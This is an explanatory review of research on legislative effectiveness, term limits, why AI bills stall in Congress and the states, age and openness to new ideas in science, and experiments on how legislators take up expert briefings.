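Most members never get a bill of their own signed into law. Congress often passes a few enormous bills, such as the yearly defence authorisation, and members try to have their own text included. The older version of the score gave them no credit for this. Since the Congress that began in 2021, the Center for Effective Lawmaking has used a computer to measure how many overlapping five-word sequences two texts share. If a law contains a substantial part of a member's bill, that member gets credit for the last three stages. In the House, the new scores have a correlation of about 0.9 with scores calculated the old way, so they rank most members similarly.

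A few members get much more of their legislation into law than a count of their own enacted bills would show. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) describes Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who introduced 59 bills between 2023 and 2025. None became law by itself, but the text of eleven was included in other laws, and he had the second-highest score among House Republicans without chairing a committee. Gary Peters of Michigan, who chaired the Senate committee on homeland security, got 15 of his own bills enacted and parts of ten more into other members' laws. One of those ten, the Digital Defense Content Provenance Act, became law as part of a defence bill.

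*Crediting Invisible Work* (Eatough and Preece, 2025) uses a broader measure of productivity that includes cosponsorship, amendments and reused text. Its supplementary materials show how each activity varied with tenure and chairmanship in the House between 1989 and 2015. The estimates in the table are per Congress and hold party status and other traits constant.

| Activity | Each further term of service | Chairing a committee |
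|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | +0.53 | +4.37 |
| Bills passed by the House | +0.10 | +3.87 |
| Bills enacted | +0.04 | +1.89 |
| Reuse of the member's text in other introduced bills | +0.34 | +2.38 |

Being a committee chair helps a member get a bill enacted about as much as 43 terms of service would, which is longer than anyone has served. It helps a member get text reused in other bills about as much as seven terms would. Experience therefore seems to help members without a chair mainly in getting their text reused, where it is useful to know which big bill is moving and whose staff is assembling it. A veteran who cares about AI can do this even if the chair of the relevant committee ignores the subject. However, text reused in an introduced bill is still far from becoming law, and it is unclear from the model how much of the gain comes from learning and how much from weaker members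 leaving.

Some lawmakers are effective without long service. Michael Lawler and Marcus Molinaro were among the ten most effective House Republicans in their first terms, and Jill Tokuda was among the top ten Democrats in hers. House committee chairs have become less productive. They averaged 1.05 enacted bills each between 2023 and 2025, the lowest figure since the scores began. Volden and Wiseman blame the decline on reforms since the mid-1990s that moved power from committees to party leaders.

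### What forced turnover does

Sixteen states limit how long their legislators can serve, according to *Out with the Old, In with the Republicans* (2025). These limits are the closest test of what happens when a legislature suddenly loses experience, because they remove veterans whom voters might have kept. They test the effect of tenure more than age, since a 70-year-old may replace a 45-year-old who has reached the limit.

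Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 for *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* and found that term limits had virtually no effect on the types of people elected. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes turnover alone will bring in lawmakers with a different feel for technology.

In *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and Powell found that majority-party leaders lost influence to governors and possibly to legislative staff. In a report for the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), Cain and Kousser (2004) found that after term limits, California's legislative committees screened out fewer of the bills they received, and members rewrote more of the committees' work at later stages. Senators more often "hijacked" bills from the lower house by replacing their contents. The legislature also became less likely to alter the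 governor's budget.

Weaker screening could be good or bad for AI legislation. A bill that a veteran chair would have blocked might get a vote. But committees are also supposed to catch drafting problems, such as a definition of AI so broad that it covers every spreadsheet, and Cain and Kousser's findings suggest that inexperienced committees catch fewer of them.

Governors gained from term limits because their agencies kept people who knew the subject. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* reports that legislators' inexperience and lack of knowledge put them at a clear disadvantage against the executive branch. Michigan had the strictest limits of any state, and Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* found that the state's legislature was weaker and its members were still close to lobbyists. By analogy, new members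 who know little about AI would have to learn about it from someone, and AI companies have both the knowledge and a reason to offer it.

Researchers disagree about how term limits affect legislative leaders. Shay (2021), in *Do Term Limits "Limit" the Speaker*, compared states between 1981 and 2015 and found that Speakers had more institutional power in states with term limits. The conflicting findings could both be true if inexperienced members give their Speaker more formal authority while the legislature as a whole loses power to the governor.

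*The Consequences of Legislative Term Limits for Policy Diffusion* (2018) argues that legislators who must soon leave office because of term limits have less reason, and less ability, to study what other states have tried. The argument is about incentives, but it is closely relevant to AI because states are experimenting with rules and could learn from one another's mistakes.

Legislators also do less when they know they are leaving. A study of about 6,200 legislators in 14 states with limits of three terms or more compared members' final permitted terms with their own earlier terms, allowing for changes among colleagues who could still run. This rules out differences in talent and background as explanations. In their last term, members introduced 1.3 to 1.6 fewer bills, from an average of 27, missed 12.7 percent of recorded votes instead of about 10 percent, and did about 8 percent less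 committee work. Their voting did not move systematically to the left or right.

Members in their final term have plenty of experience, so lack of skill can't explain the decline, but they no longer need to impress voters. The decline is fairly small. It would apply to a 40-year-old as much as to an 80-year-old, so it is useful evidence about the effect of time horizons apart from age. An age limit would create the same kind of final term. Volden and Wiseman found a similar decline among senators who had decided to retire, whose scores were 0.16 lower, other things being equal.

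### Where AI bills stall

*From Proposals to Enactment* (Khan, Rushdi and Akengin) tracks the outcomes of 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025. Of these, 89 stalled in committee and 26 saw no action after introduction. Another 14 expired, 13 sat on a calendar without a vote, one failed and three passed. None of the three that passed concerned AI safety.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The outcomes add up to 146 bills, not 150. The paper puts the share of AI bills that reached a final outcome at 4.23 percent, compared with 6.25 percent of all bills, but four bills out of 150 is only 2.7 percent. Some bills had also had little time to advance. The Congress that began in January 2025 lasts until January 2027, so a bill introduced in July 2025 might still have been waiting for action. The categories also leave out bills whose text was absorbed into other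 laws, such as Peters's provenance bill. Congress has probably done somewhat more about AI than three bills out of 150 implies, but the main finding, that most AI bills get stuck in committee, is hardly in doubt.

Khan and colleagues fitted a statistical model with twelve predictors to find out which bills stall. Eight described the bill's subject, such as deepfakes or job security. The other four were the chamber, the sponsor's party, the number of sponsors and whether they came from both parties. Only the number of sponsors stood out, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. The researchers suggest that broad coalitions lead to more debate. But the result has a p-value of 0.027, and with twelve predictors the correction they describe would normally require a value below about 0.004, so the result may well be due to chance.

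They describe a procedural obstacle. Committee leaders can kill a bill that they decide does not fit their agenda by taking no action on it. The data do not include the age or tenure of sponsors or chairs, so the analysis cannot show whether older or longer-serving chairs block more AI bills, and it gives no reason to think they do. Most bills on every subject fail, and a 45-year-old chair would face the same crowded schedule and the same party leaders as a 75-year-old.

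A later paper, *Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, lists gaps in expertise and committee delays among the main correlates of stalling. None of the twelve predictors in the earlier model measured what members knew, so the claim about expertise needs other evidence.

The Republican six-year limit on committee chairs offers a way to study whether long service helps or slows technology lawmaking. When a chair has to step down while the party keeps its majority, the committee gets a new chair without a change of party. A researcher could record each chair's age and years of service and compare how many technology bills the committee marked up before and after the handover. AI bills alone would provide too few cases, but bills on privacy, telecommunications and the internet go back decades.

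In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues examined 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that states enacted AI bills at eight times the federal rate. State legislators are younger than members of Congress, but states also differ in their rules, their calendars and how often one party controls the whole government, so the gap is poor evidence about the effect of age. Within the states, referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while agreement between the parties mattered most for whether a bill became law.

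That second barrier may be higher where terms are limited. The multi-state study described in *A look at term limits* found that limits had made legislatures more polarised and less experienced. Term limits might therefore lead to more AI bills leaving committee but fewer of them being signed.

### Do experienced members neglect new subjects?

Eatough and Preece found that members introduce about half a bill more with each further term, which suggests that long service doesn't make them passive. But their figures count bills on every subject, and a member could introduce more farm bills each year while never introducing one on AI. The figures therefore don't test the trade-off that people who favour turnover often assume, in which long-serving members know how to pass laws but stick to the subjects they already know, while newcomers are open to new ones.

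Being new to office does not guarantee new priorities, at least outside technology. The older challengers in McClean's study of Japan were also new to the job, but they did not raise child welfare spending.

Individual cases are mixed. Frank Pallone had the sixth-highest score among House Democrats between 2023 and 2025, and Jeff Merkley and Dick Durbin were among the ten highest-scoring Senate Democrats. All three are skilled legislators with little enthusiasm for AI, as the trade-off predicts, but Pallone still wants to regulate it. Chuck Grassley has been in Congress for more than half a century and leads the AI whistleblower bill in the Senate.

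Any trade-off between long service and work on new technology is most likely to come from specialisation. Volden and Wiseman note that more than 70 percent of Tokuda's bills concerned Hawaii, and their research finds that members become more effective by concentrating on a subject. A member with limited staff who has spent twenty years mastering farm subsidies would give up a good deal by starting again with AI, and could be slower than a newcomer to take it up. A colleague who spent those years on privacy or telecommunications would give up much less and could be quicker than a newcomer, because the companies, the agencies and many of the arguments would be familiar.

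## What does research on age and creativity say about openness to new ideas?

Long-serving lawmakers who have mastered farm subsidies may not want to start again with AI. Critics of old legislatures often offer a simpler explanation, that people become less open to new ideas as they age. Economists, sociologists and historians have tested that belief on scientists, inventors and business managers, so their results apply to lawmakers only by analogy.

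Producing a new idea is a different task from accepting someone else's. In the 1960s a small number of geologists worked out the theory of plate tectonics, which holds that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. Other geologists only had to decide whether to believe it. Legislators are usually in the position of those other geologists. They seldom invent a way to regulate AI, but they decide which proposals to take up from researchers, companies, aides and other states, such as safety audits or licences for developers. So evidence on whether older people resist other people's ideas matters more here than evidence on the age at which people have their own best ideas.

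### When scientists and founders do their best work

In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), the economist Benjamin Jones studied Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors and found that the age at which they made their major advances rose by about six years over the 20th century. Innovators at the end of the century began producing major ideas about eight years later than those at its beginning, and they did not make up for the late start by producing more after early middle age. Jones attributes this to a growing "burden of knowledge", meaning that newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. In his overview *As Science Evolves*, he argues that the same burden leads researchers to specialise and work in teams.

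*Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) compares 525 Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine. The share of prize-winning physicists who had done the winning work by the age of 40 fell from 78 percent in 1934 to 19 percent in 2000. Human brains did not change in those 66 years, so biological ageing cannot explain the shift. Physics was unusually open to the young when quantum mechanics was new, because older physicists' knowledge was less of an advantage. AI policy may be at a similar stage, which would make a newcomer's lack of background less of a handicap than it is in tax law.

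Young people may also have more of the great successes simply because they produce more work. Suppose a scientist publishes 30 papers in the first twenty years and 10 in the next twenty, and every paper has the same chance of becoming the most cited. The chance that the most cited paper comes from the first twenty years is 75 percent, even though quality never declined. The review *Science of science* gives this higher output as one reason why younger researchers make most major discoveries.

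The same problem can distort comparisons of legislators. A member who introduces 50 bills has more chances to include one on AI than a colleague who introduces 10. Rouse and colleagues allowed for this in their study of Millennials.

Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, removed the effect of output by looking at the order of each scientist's papers. The most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which researchers now call the random impact rule. Liu and colleagues, in a study that first appeared as *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), found that the rule also held for artists' and film directors' most successful works. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, points out that the result for scientists is surprising because their papers get fewer citations on average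 as their careers go on.

The rule has exceptions. According to *Scientific elite revisited* (2020), Nobel laureates' prize-winning work tends to come early, although their other top papers follow the rule. This may be partly because the prize often comes decades after the discovery and only living people can win it, which favours those who made their discoveries young. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) covers the eleven years around the point when American academics receive tenure, a permanent university post. The rule held in every comparison group, including scientists working outside universities, but not among these academics. Incentives and job security therefore seem to affect when people do their best work, apart from any effect of age.

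Business founders also do well in middle age. Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, used US government records on 2.7 million people who started companies. Among the fastest-growing one in a thousand new firms, the founders were 45 on average when they began. A 50-year-old founder was about 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to build a firm with exceptional growth. People choose whether to start a company, though, so the 50-year-old founders may be more energetic or better connected than most people their age.

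### Do scientists become less disruptive?

*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, *Science*, May 2026) examined 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. It distinguished two kinds of creativity. Novel papers connect ideas that nobody had linked before, and disruptive papers replace established ideas (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). Novelty increased over a scientist's career while disruption fell. Lingfei Wu, one of the researchers, told Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that ageing people "are not less creative, they are just creative differently".

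To measure disruption, the researchers looked at how later papers cite a given paper and the older works in its bibliography. They counted the later papers that cite it but none of those older works (a), those that cite both (b), and those that cite only the older works (c). The index is

disruption = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and the older works, and two cite only the older works, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. A high score is meant to show that a paper has replaced its predecessors, because later authors tend to cite it without citing them.

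Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index measures a citation pattern, which is not the same as a breakthrough. A paper cited by only three later papers can score 0.33 if two of them cite it without its sources and one cites it with them. They also used the researchers' own figures to name the countries that the original chart had left unlabelled. The most "disruptive" were Iraq, where 57.5 percent of papers had a positive score, and Nigeria, with 56 percent. China, whose scientists have almost the same average career length, came 66th with 26.9 percent. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that a high score may partly reflect a small or poorly funded research system, or authors who replace international references with local ones.

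This makes the decline within careers hard to interpret, though it doesn't refute it. An experienced scientist who cites the classics that everyone else also cites will tend to get a lower disruption score, even if the paper is just as original. Another re-test, *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), found that several alternative measures also fell with academic age, including one meant to identify foundational work. It concludes that the disruption index mostly captures how far a paper generalises earlier work rather than whether it overturns a field. Older scientists' papers are cited differently, but nobody has established that they contain fewer revolutionary ideas.

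Cui and colleagues also studied the end of compulsory retirement at American universities, which could require professors to retire at 70 until 1994. They found that American papers afterwards cited older work than British ones did. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the gap was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years, and that the age of references had been rising in both countries long before 1994. In a different database, the average age of references in papers from 1995 to 2024 was 10 years for American papers and 9.9 for British ones. The evidence that ending compulsory retirement made American scientists rely more on older work is therefore weak.

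"Academic age" in this research means years since a scientist's first publication, which is closer to what political scientists call tenure than to age. A 50-year-old who began research at 45 has the same academic age as a 30-year-old who began at 25. It is also hard to tell from the data which scientists left academia. Park Jonghwa, a biomedical engineer quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, warned that scientists with disruptive tendencies might quit academia earlier, making those who remain look more conservative even if no one had changed.

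Scientists also differ a great deal in how they age. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, separated generalists from specialists by measuring how quickly each scientist added research fields as they published more papers. Every tenfold increase in papers multiplied the number of fields by about five for Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics and computer science, but by only about 1.7 for the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi.

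Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a paper in the most disruptive 5 percent fell with academic age in every group. But generalists late in their careers were about as likely to write such a paper as specialists early in theirs. Generalists also published fewer papers, which may be why they have become rarer. These results rely on the same disputed index. They also do not show that changing fields keeps a scientist inventive, since inventive people may be more likely to change fields.

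### Do old scientists reject new theories?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that knows it from the start. This claim, often shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time," is about accepting ideas, so it is closer to the worry about old legislators than research on producing ideas is. Direct tests have given it little support.

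*Planck's Principle* (Hull, Tessner and Diamond, 1978) tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists on Darwin's theory of evolution from 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, to 1869. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted the theory. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes the result more strongly, reporting that age had no influence.

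*Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (Messeri, 1988) found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, which contradicts Planck. A professor with an established reputation may have risked less by backing an unpopular theory than a lecturer who still needed a job. Diamond (1980) found that age was a weak factor in whether economic historians accepted cliometrics, which applies economic theory and statistics to history.

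These were famous theories that eventually had overwhelming evidence behind them. Ordinary new ideas, such as a new laboratory technique or a newly discovered protein, are easier to ignore, and younger researchers do seem more open to them. Packalen and Bhattacharya's *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019) used the text of more than 20 million biomedical articles to identify new ideas and see who built on them. Papers by younger researchers were more likely to do so. The papers most likely to build on newer ideas had a young first author, who usually does most of the work, and an experienced last author, who usually runs the laboratory.

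Packalen and Bhattacharya measured ideas by words, so the objections to the disruption index do not apply to their result. However, their measure does not capture how well researchers judge new ideas. Many new ideas in biomedicine fail, and a researcher who waits for better evidence will look slow on it.

In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an early version of the research on ageing scientists, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) followed 1.1 million researchers who had published for at least twenty years. The works a scientist cited were about eight years old on average at the start of a career and about twelve years old after forty years. The share of references at least ten years old rose from 25 to 40 percent. The source a scientist cited most often was usually published just before their own first paper.

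The works that scientists cited grew older by about one month for each year of their careers, or four years over four decades. If the scientists had stopped reading after their first paper, the increase would have been a full year each year, so most of them kept up with most of what was new. James Evans, one of the researchers, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas", which greatly overstates this shift. Some of the increase could also be a period effect, because scientists of every age now cite older work than their predecessors did, but the researchers found that individual scientists' references aged faster than the average for all papers.

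The researchers also argued that older scientists actively defend old ideas. The share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 percent over thirty years of a career, and scientists directed more of this criticism at authors younger than themselves than chance would predict. In the 2022 version, a computer counted any citation that contrasted or compared two works as critical, including neutral comparisons of results. The later version counted only sentences that challenge or question the cited work, and annotators labelled 20,000 of them by hand. Even these sentences may not show a defence of old ideas, since criticising new work is part of a senior scientist's job and some of the criticism is presumably right.

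The study also found that scientists cited newer work if they collaborated with younger colleagues, moved to another institution or changed topics, while the references of those who succeeded early aged faster. The researchers conclude that such changes slow intellectual ageing. But they compared scientists who had made the changes with scientists who had not, and those who keep up with new work may be more likely to change topics in the first place. Steimer mentions that references may also age because senior scientists spend more time on administration and have less left for reading. Committee chairs in Congress have the same problem, which comes from the job more than from age.

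*Old and Connected versus Young and Creative* (Cheng and Weinberg, 2024) found that young biomedical researchers were more open to adopting new ideas, but that mid-career researchers' ideas spread most widely. Young innovators' ideas spread mainly among people close to them, who were often young as well. Mid-career innovators were more central in the network of researchers and reached people further away.

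### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The research that most strongly supports Planck is *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), which examined medical and biological research after the deaths of 452 eminent scientists rather than comparing young and old scientists. The scientists died while still active, between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61. The study matched 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked to 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died, then compared how many papers appeared in each group before and after the deaths.

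| Papers in the star's subfield after the death | Change relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| By anyone | +5.2% (too uncertain to rely on) |
| By the star's past co-authors | −20.7% |
| By people who had never worked with the star | +8.6% |
| By such outsiders, among the 1% most cited papers of their year | +38% |

The last figure is e^0.320 − 1, where 0.320 is a coefficient from their model. Outsiders therefore added some very influential papers. These papers mostly cited newer work than before and drew less on the star's publications, but they addressed the subfield's usual problems. The researchers found little sign that they overturned its ideas.

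Most of the newcomers came from other fields, and many had long publication records, so they were not necessarily young. Scientists publishing their first paper wrote only about 1 percent of the articles in these subfields. The deaths removed a dominant figure and experienced people from elsewhere moved in, so the result is more about seniority and reputation than age.

The stars did not seem to keep outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. The increase in outsiders after a star's death was larger when the star had been especially accomplished, which suggests that outsiders did not want to compete with someone so famous. Fewer outsiders came in after the death when the star's collaborators held positions with influence over funding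 or publication.

### Young managers in firms already open to change

Much of a business manager's work, like a lawmaker's but unlike a scientist's, is deciding which of other people's ideas to support. In *Young, Restless and Creative*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Celik (2014) found that companies with younger managers did better on patent-based measures of radical invention, such as how often later patents cited their patents and how many areas of technology drew on them.

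Companies with younger managers may have more radical patents because companies already open to change tend to hire younger managers. Suppose a software company that already bets on risky projects hires a 40-year-old chief executive because she fits its culture, while a cautious manufacturer hires a 60-year-old for the same reason. The software company will have more radical patents, but it would probably have had them under the 60-year-old too. When the researchers accounted for this pattern, the effect of having a younger manager was still positive but small.

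Voters may sort candidates in the same way, which is the problem that studies of close elections are designed to avoid.

### Reasoning speed and accumulated knowledge

Psychologists distinguish fluid abilities, such as solving an unfamiliar puzzle quickly, from crystallised ones, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Processing speed declines gradually from early adulthood, and reasoning on unfamiliar problems also weakens, while vocabulary and knowledge usually keep growing into the sixties before they level off or fall. Comparing people of different ages at one time can exaggerate the decline, because later generations have had more schooling and do better on many tests. The Seattle Longitudinal Study, which has retested the same adults since 1956, found that most abilities held up until about 60 and then declined, slowly at first. Dementia becomes much more common after 80. People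 of the same age also differ widely, so knowing that a senator is 75 reveals little about how well they reason. A slower lawmaker may struggle to follow up on an evasive answer at a hearing, but reading a bill over several days depends more on knowledge and patience.

### What carries over to legislatures

The evidence on accepting theories is the most relevant to lawmakers on questions of fact. A senator can learn from test results whether a new AI model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, much as a geologist could learn about plate tectonics from measurements of the sea floor. If older scientists accepted Darwin's theory and plate tectonics about as readily as younger ones, there is little reason to expect older lawmakers to reject such results because of their age. However, scientists have years of training in weighing evidence, and a lawmaker of any age may have none.

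Much of AI policy is a question of values rather than fact. Senators who agree on what a model can do may still disagree on how much risk is acceptable or who should pay for any damage it causes. These questions have no equivalent of a correct scientific theory that everyone eventually accepts, so a lawmaker who rejects a proposal may be stubborn or may have different values.

Lawmakers could become attached to their early ideas, as scientists do. Members who first learned technology policy when the aim was to help small internet companies grow may keep favoring the same remedies now that the companies are enormous. This would be both a cohort effect and an effect of long service. The research on scientists suggests that the effect should be moderate, and weaker among members who change committees or work closely with younger colleagues. Aides are the closest equivalent to young co-authors,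 but they can't put a new idea into law without the member's agreement.

Researchers could use bills to test whether age affects how quickly lawmakers take up new ideas. They could find when a technical term such as "foundation model" or "deepfake" first appeared in a legislature and which members soon used it in their own bills, much as Packalen and Bhattacharya did with biomedical ideas. They would need to compare the share of each member's bills that contain new terms, since members who introduce more bills will use more of them. But staff or lobbyists may choose a bill's wording, whereas scientists usually have more say over their own papers.

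A dominant figure may have a stronger effect in a legislature than in science. Few of the star scientists Azoulay and colleagues studied could block anyone's work, but a committee chair can keep a rival's bill from a vote. Even a chair who never does so may discourage others from taking up the subject, as a famous scientist does. When such a chair leaves, members who had avoided the subject may start working on it. The study's findings suggest that they would often be experienced people from other committees, so this renewal does not depend on electing younger members.

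Research on producing ideas applies much less well to lawmaking. Scientists choose their topics and get credit for being first, so they gain little from repeating a known result. A legislator who copies another state's successful law word for word, however, may have done an excellent job. Inventors and founders can also make up for many failures with one rare success, while a law binds everyone even if it turns out badly. So neither the high average age of successful founders nor the youth of some great physicists is a reason to prefer legislators of that age.

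Elections and parties also affect whether lawmakers act on new ideas they accept. A scientist convinced of a new theory can start using it immediately, but a member of Congress convinced that AI companies need outside audits still has to consider voters, donors and party leaders, and may vote against the idea. Career incentives seem to make young politicians act differently, and those incentives would apply even if people of every age were equally open-minded.

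Congress has many members older than the people in these studies. The star scientists died at 61 on average, and a researcher with a forty-year career is typically in their sixties, so the evidence applies much better to a 60-year-old representative than to a senator of 85 or 90. At those ages, any effect of age on openness to new ideas would be harder to separate from the effects of illness, and seriously ill lawmakers may rely on their staff to an extent the public cannot see.

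## What decides whether lawmakers take up expert advice?

Even healthy lawmakers can't be experts on farm subsidies, missile defence and AI, so they learn most of what they know about a new technology from aides, colleagues, witnesses and lobbyists. Expertise uptake is whether officials seek, read and act on specialist advice. Researchers have tested it by e-mailing legislators or briefing them in person, then recording what they did.

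### E-mails about AI to 7,300 offices

In late 2021, two political scientists worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to e-mail about 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, describe the experiment. Every e-mail invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December. Chance decided which of three kinds of message an office received:

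- a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition
- expert information, with a fact sheet
- basic background on the think tank, which served as the control

Each kind of e-mail came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics, so there were six e-mails in all. The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar.

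Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control message, and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two worked equally well. These are relative gains, so the number of additional offices that engaged may be small. If 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control message (an invented figure), 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to stories. The ethical version did as well as the economic one among legislators of both parties.

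Clicking on a link also doesn't mean a lawmaker will act on the advice. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies, so a message that attracts attention may still lose legislators' support.

Engagement was higher in more professional legislatures, meaning those where serving is closer to a well-supported, full-time job. Political scientists usually measure professionalism by staff, pay and session length. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, and their members may have no staff to read e-mails about AI or attend webinars.

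Offices also engaged more in states that had not yet passed any AI laws, perhaps because they knew they had more to learn. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most but are also the hardest to reach.

States were not randomly assigned professional legislatures or earlier AI laws, so these two findings are weaker than the comparison between messages. Both findings also describe states rather than individual legislators. The e-mails went to offices, where an aide may have clicked instead of the legislator, so comparing how older and younger legislators respond to such e-mails would partly compare their aides.

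### Fifteen minutes on four bills

Adam Zelizer reached legislators in person by working as an unpaid intern in an unnamed Southern state legislature. His doctoral dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), describes how he briefed members on behalf of the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group interested in the needs of former soldiers.

In 2015 Zelizer's experiment included 76 members of the lower house and 16 bills about veterans. He randomly picked four of the bills for each member, gave the member a one-page report on each, and discussed all four in a meeting of about 15 minutes. He told members that the caucus had not endorsed the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted.

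He then looked at cosponsorship, which means publicly signing on to a colleague's bill. Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had been briefed on, compared with 8.1 percent of the bills they had not. Over 304 bill briefings, that is about 16 extra cosponsorships, or one for every five meetings.

One of the bills contained a drafting error serious enough to turn powerful lobbyists against it, and Zelizer's briefings covered it critically. Members he had briefed were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it than unbriefed members, 93 percent of whom voted yes. They were also less likely to cosponsor it, but that difference was not statistically significant. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards, but it implies that legislators can use warnings as well as recommendations.

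Briefings had almost no effect on legislators who rarely cosponsored the bill sponsor's other proposals, but they roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1 to 10.7 percent, among those with an average record of doing so. Zelizer notes in the journal version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), that the briefings therefore increased polarisation, because they persuaded only the members who were already inclined to agree.

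In a separate experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly selected bills. Support for those bills rose most among members who were not in the sponsor's party. Legislators are usually less willing to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor's ideology is close to their own, and the discussions nearly removed this reluctance.

Bills could fail for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. One proposal would have stopped students in military training from losing a state scholarship for taking extra classes. It was popular and easy to understand, but it would have cost more than $200,000 a year, and it failed.

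### How one informed member reaches others

Most legislators in this state shared office suites, where their assistants sat together in a common room. Zelizer had a desk in one of these rooms and noticed that the assistants talked constantly. In 2016 he repeated the experiment with another 16 bills, then combined the two years to see whether briefing one legislator also affected an officemate.

The table shows how many percentage points each situation added to the cosponsorship rate, compared with bills on which neither officemate had a briefing. Members cosponsored 10.4 percent of those bills. Standard errors are in brackets.

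| Bills | Only the member had a briefing | Only the officemate had a briefing | Both had a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +4.5 (1.9) | +3.5 (1.6) | +11.8 (2.9) |
| Failed in committee | +5.2 (2.2) | +0.3 (1.9) | +9.5 (3.6) |
| Reached the floor | +3.4 (3.3) | +8.6 (2.9) | +13.9 (5.0) |

Briefing a legislator's officemate made a clear difference only for bills that reached the floor. Zelizer thinks this is because legislators ask a colleague for guidance, or "take a cue", when they are about to have to vote. He estimates in his dissertation that every ten cosponsorships his briefings produced directly led to about eight more among officemates. In a 2022 interview for Grossmann's podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he put the figure at about six. Both estimates are imprecise. Members also tend to choose suites with friends, so friendship may spread information more than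 sharing an office does.

The source of a briefing may also matter. In 2016 an advocate from a veterans' interest group, instead of Zelizer, briefed some of the legislators. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) estimates the effect of the advocate's briefings at 0.7 points and that of Zelizer's briefings that year at 4.4. Each estimate has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so they are too imprecise to show that legislators trusted the advocate less.

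Christian Fong found a similar pattern in Congress in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* (2020). He studied members who joined a committee in the middle of a term, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved to another committee. Committee members go to hearings and read bills, so they and their aides learn the subject. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills voted with that member about four more times per session on bills in the committee's area. This is a small number, but these colleagues already agreed 73 percent of the time, so there was little disagreement left to remove. Some of the extra votes may have been favours, because a committee seat also brings power.

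If members follow informed colleagues, a legislature's average age matters less than who its specialists are. In a chamber of 100 members with an average age of 60, replacing five 75-year-olds with five 35-year-olds lowers the average to 58. But if none of the newcomers knows much about AI, the other 95 members have nobody new to ask. If instead a 60-year-old engineer replaces a 60-year-old member and joins the technology committee, the average stays the same, but dozens of colleagues gain someone whose vote they can follow.

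In the legislature Zelizer studied, some of the specialists came to their subject through life outside politics. Only 25 of the 99 representatives were veterans, but they sponsored 30 of the 43 veterans' bills introduced in the lower house.

Relying on specialists is also risky. If a specialist gets most of their information from one AI company, their colleagues will copy the company's view without knowing where it came from.

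Zelizer and Fong did not study technology bills, so their findings apply to AI only by analogy. Veterans' bills are popular and bipartisan, and Zelizer told Grossmann he expects cues to matter much less on contested issues, where legislators already have better information. AI was probably closer to the veterans' bills in 2019 than it is now. But many details of AI law, such as how to define a "developer", are still obscure enough that most members would need to ask somebody.

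### Whom legislators say they listen to

After the e-mail experiment, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, which they report in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Only 129 offices (about 2 percent) responded, from 44 states, and staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. The respondents resembled state legislators overall in sex and length of service, but 65 percent were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. People who answer a survey about AI are also probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

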